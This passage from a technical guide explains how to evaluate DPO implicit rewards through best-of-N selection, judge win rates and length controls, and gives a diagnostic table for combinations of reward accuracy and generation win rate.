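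As another invented example, suppose 40% of the answers to 200 mathematics problems are correct, the picked answers are correct on 52% of the problems, and at least one answer is correct on 70%. Picking by reward then gains 12 percentage points out of a possible 30. If the differences in step 4 have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the reward is clearly better than chance.

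Grading every answer to open-ended prompts takes a lot of work, so a judge can instead compare each picked answer with one drawn at random from the rest. A win rate clearly above 50% shows that the reward helps. The usual precautions against judge bias apply. Picking the longest answer is a useful control, because if it does just as well, the implicit reward may have learned little except length. If an explicit reward model is available, it should be tested the same way.

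The result for one N may not hold for another. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-0.6B, Gao and colleagues' DPO reward picked a correct answer 41.6% of the time from 4 samples, 42.6% from 16 and 42.2% from 64, so the extra samples made little difference. With their prefix-value reward, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.6%. More samples can also make the chosen answer worse, since a larger set is more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model as the ground truth and selecting answers with another trained on its labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that how far a reward can be optimised before answers get worse also depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. An evaluator can generate 64 answers per prompt once and draw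 smaller sets from them to test N = 4 and 16.

Pairwise accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, two ways of scoring answers with the same Qwen2.5 model differed by 3.1 points in pairwise accuracy (61.3% and 58.2%), but by only 0.3 points when choosing the best of four answers.

The test needs small changes for other uses. If the reward will label training pairs, the evaluator should also use it to pick the worst answer, then count how often the "best" answer is better than the "worst". If the reward will guide reinforcement learning, it is useful to measure how often it puts an answer on the correct side of the average for its prompt. Ono and colleagues explain that this side determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely in methods that compare samples with their group's average.

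### The four combinations of scores

Label noise limits reward accuracy, so a fixed threshold such as 70% isn't a good definition of a high score. A better standard is the accuracy of an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. For generation, the natural standard is a 50% win rate against the checkpoint from which DPO started.

| Reward accuracy | Win rate | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
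| High | High | DPO improved both abilities, or the labels and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers | Repeat with a different judge and with pairs of equal length |
| High | Low | Training went on too long, probability moved to worse answers, or the test pairs are unlike what the model writes | Compare earlier checkpoints, then look at KL divergence and the log-probabilities of chosen answers |
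| Low | High | The evaluator used the wrong reference model or scoring formula, the model trained on its own answers, or the pairs have noisy labels | Compute the DPO loss on the training pairs, then run the own-sample test |
| Low | Low | Training was too short or $\beta$ too high, or the labels are unreliable | Measure reward accuracy on the training pairs |

When a model scores low on both evaluations, its accuracy on the training pairs distinguishes between the main explanations. If that accuracy is also low, the model has not fitted its data, and a longer run or a lower $\beta$ may help. If it is high, the model has learned the training pairs but has not generalised to new ones. In that case, the next step is to have people relabel about a hundred pairs before spending more on training, because changing the settings is unlikely to help if they often disagree with the recorded labels.
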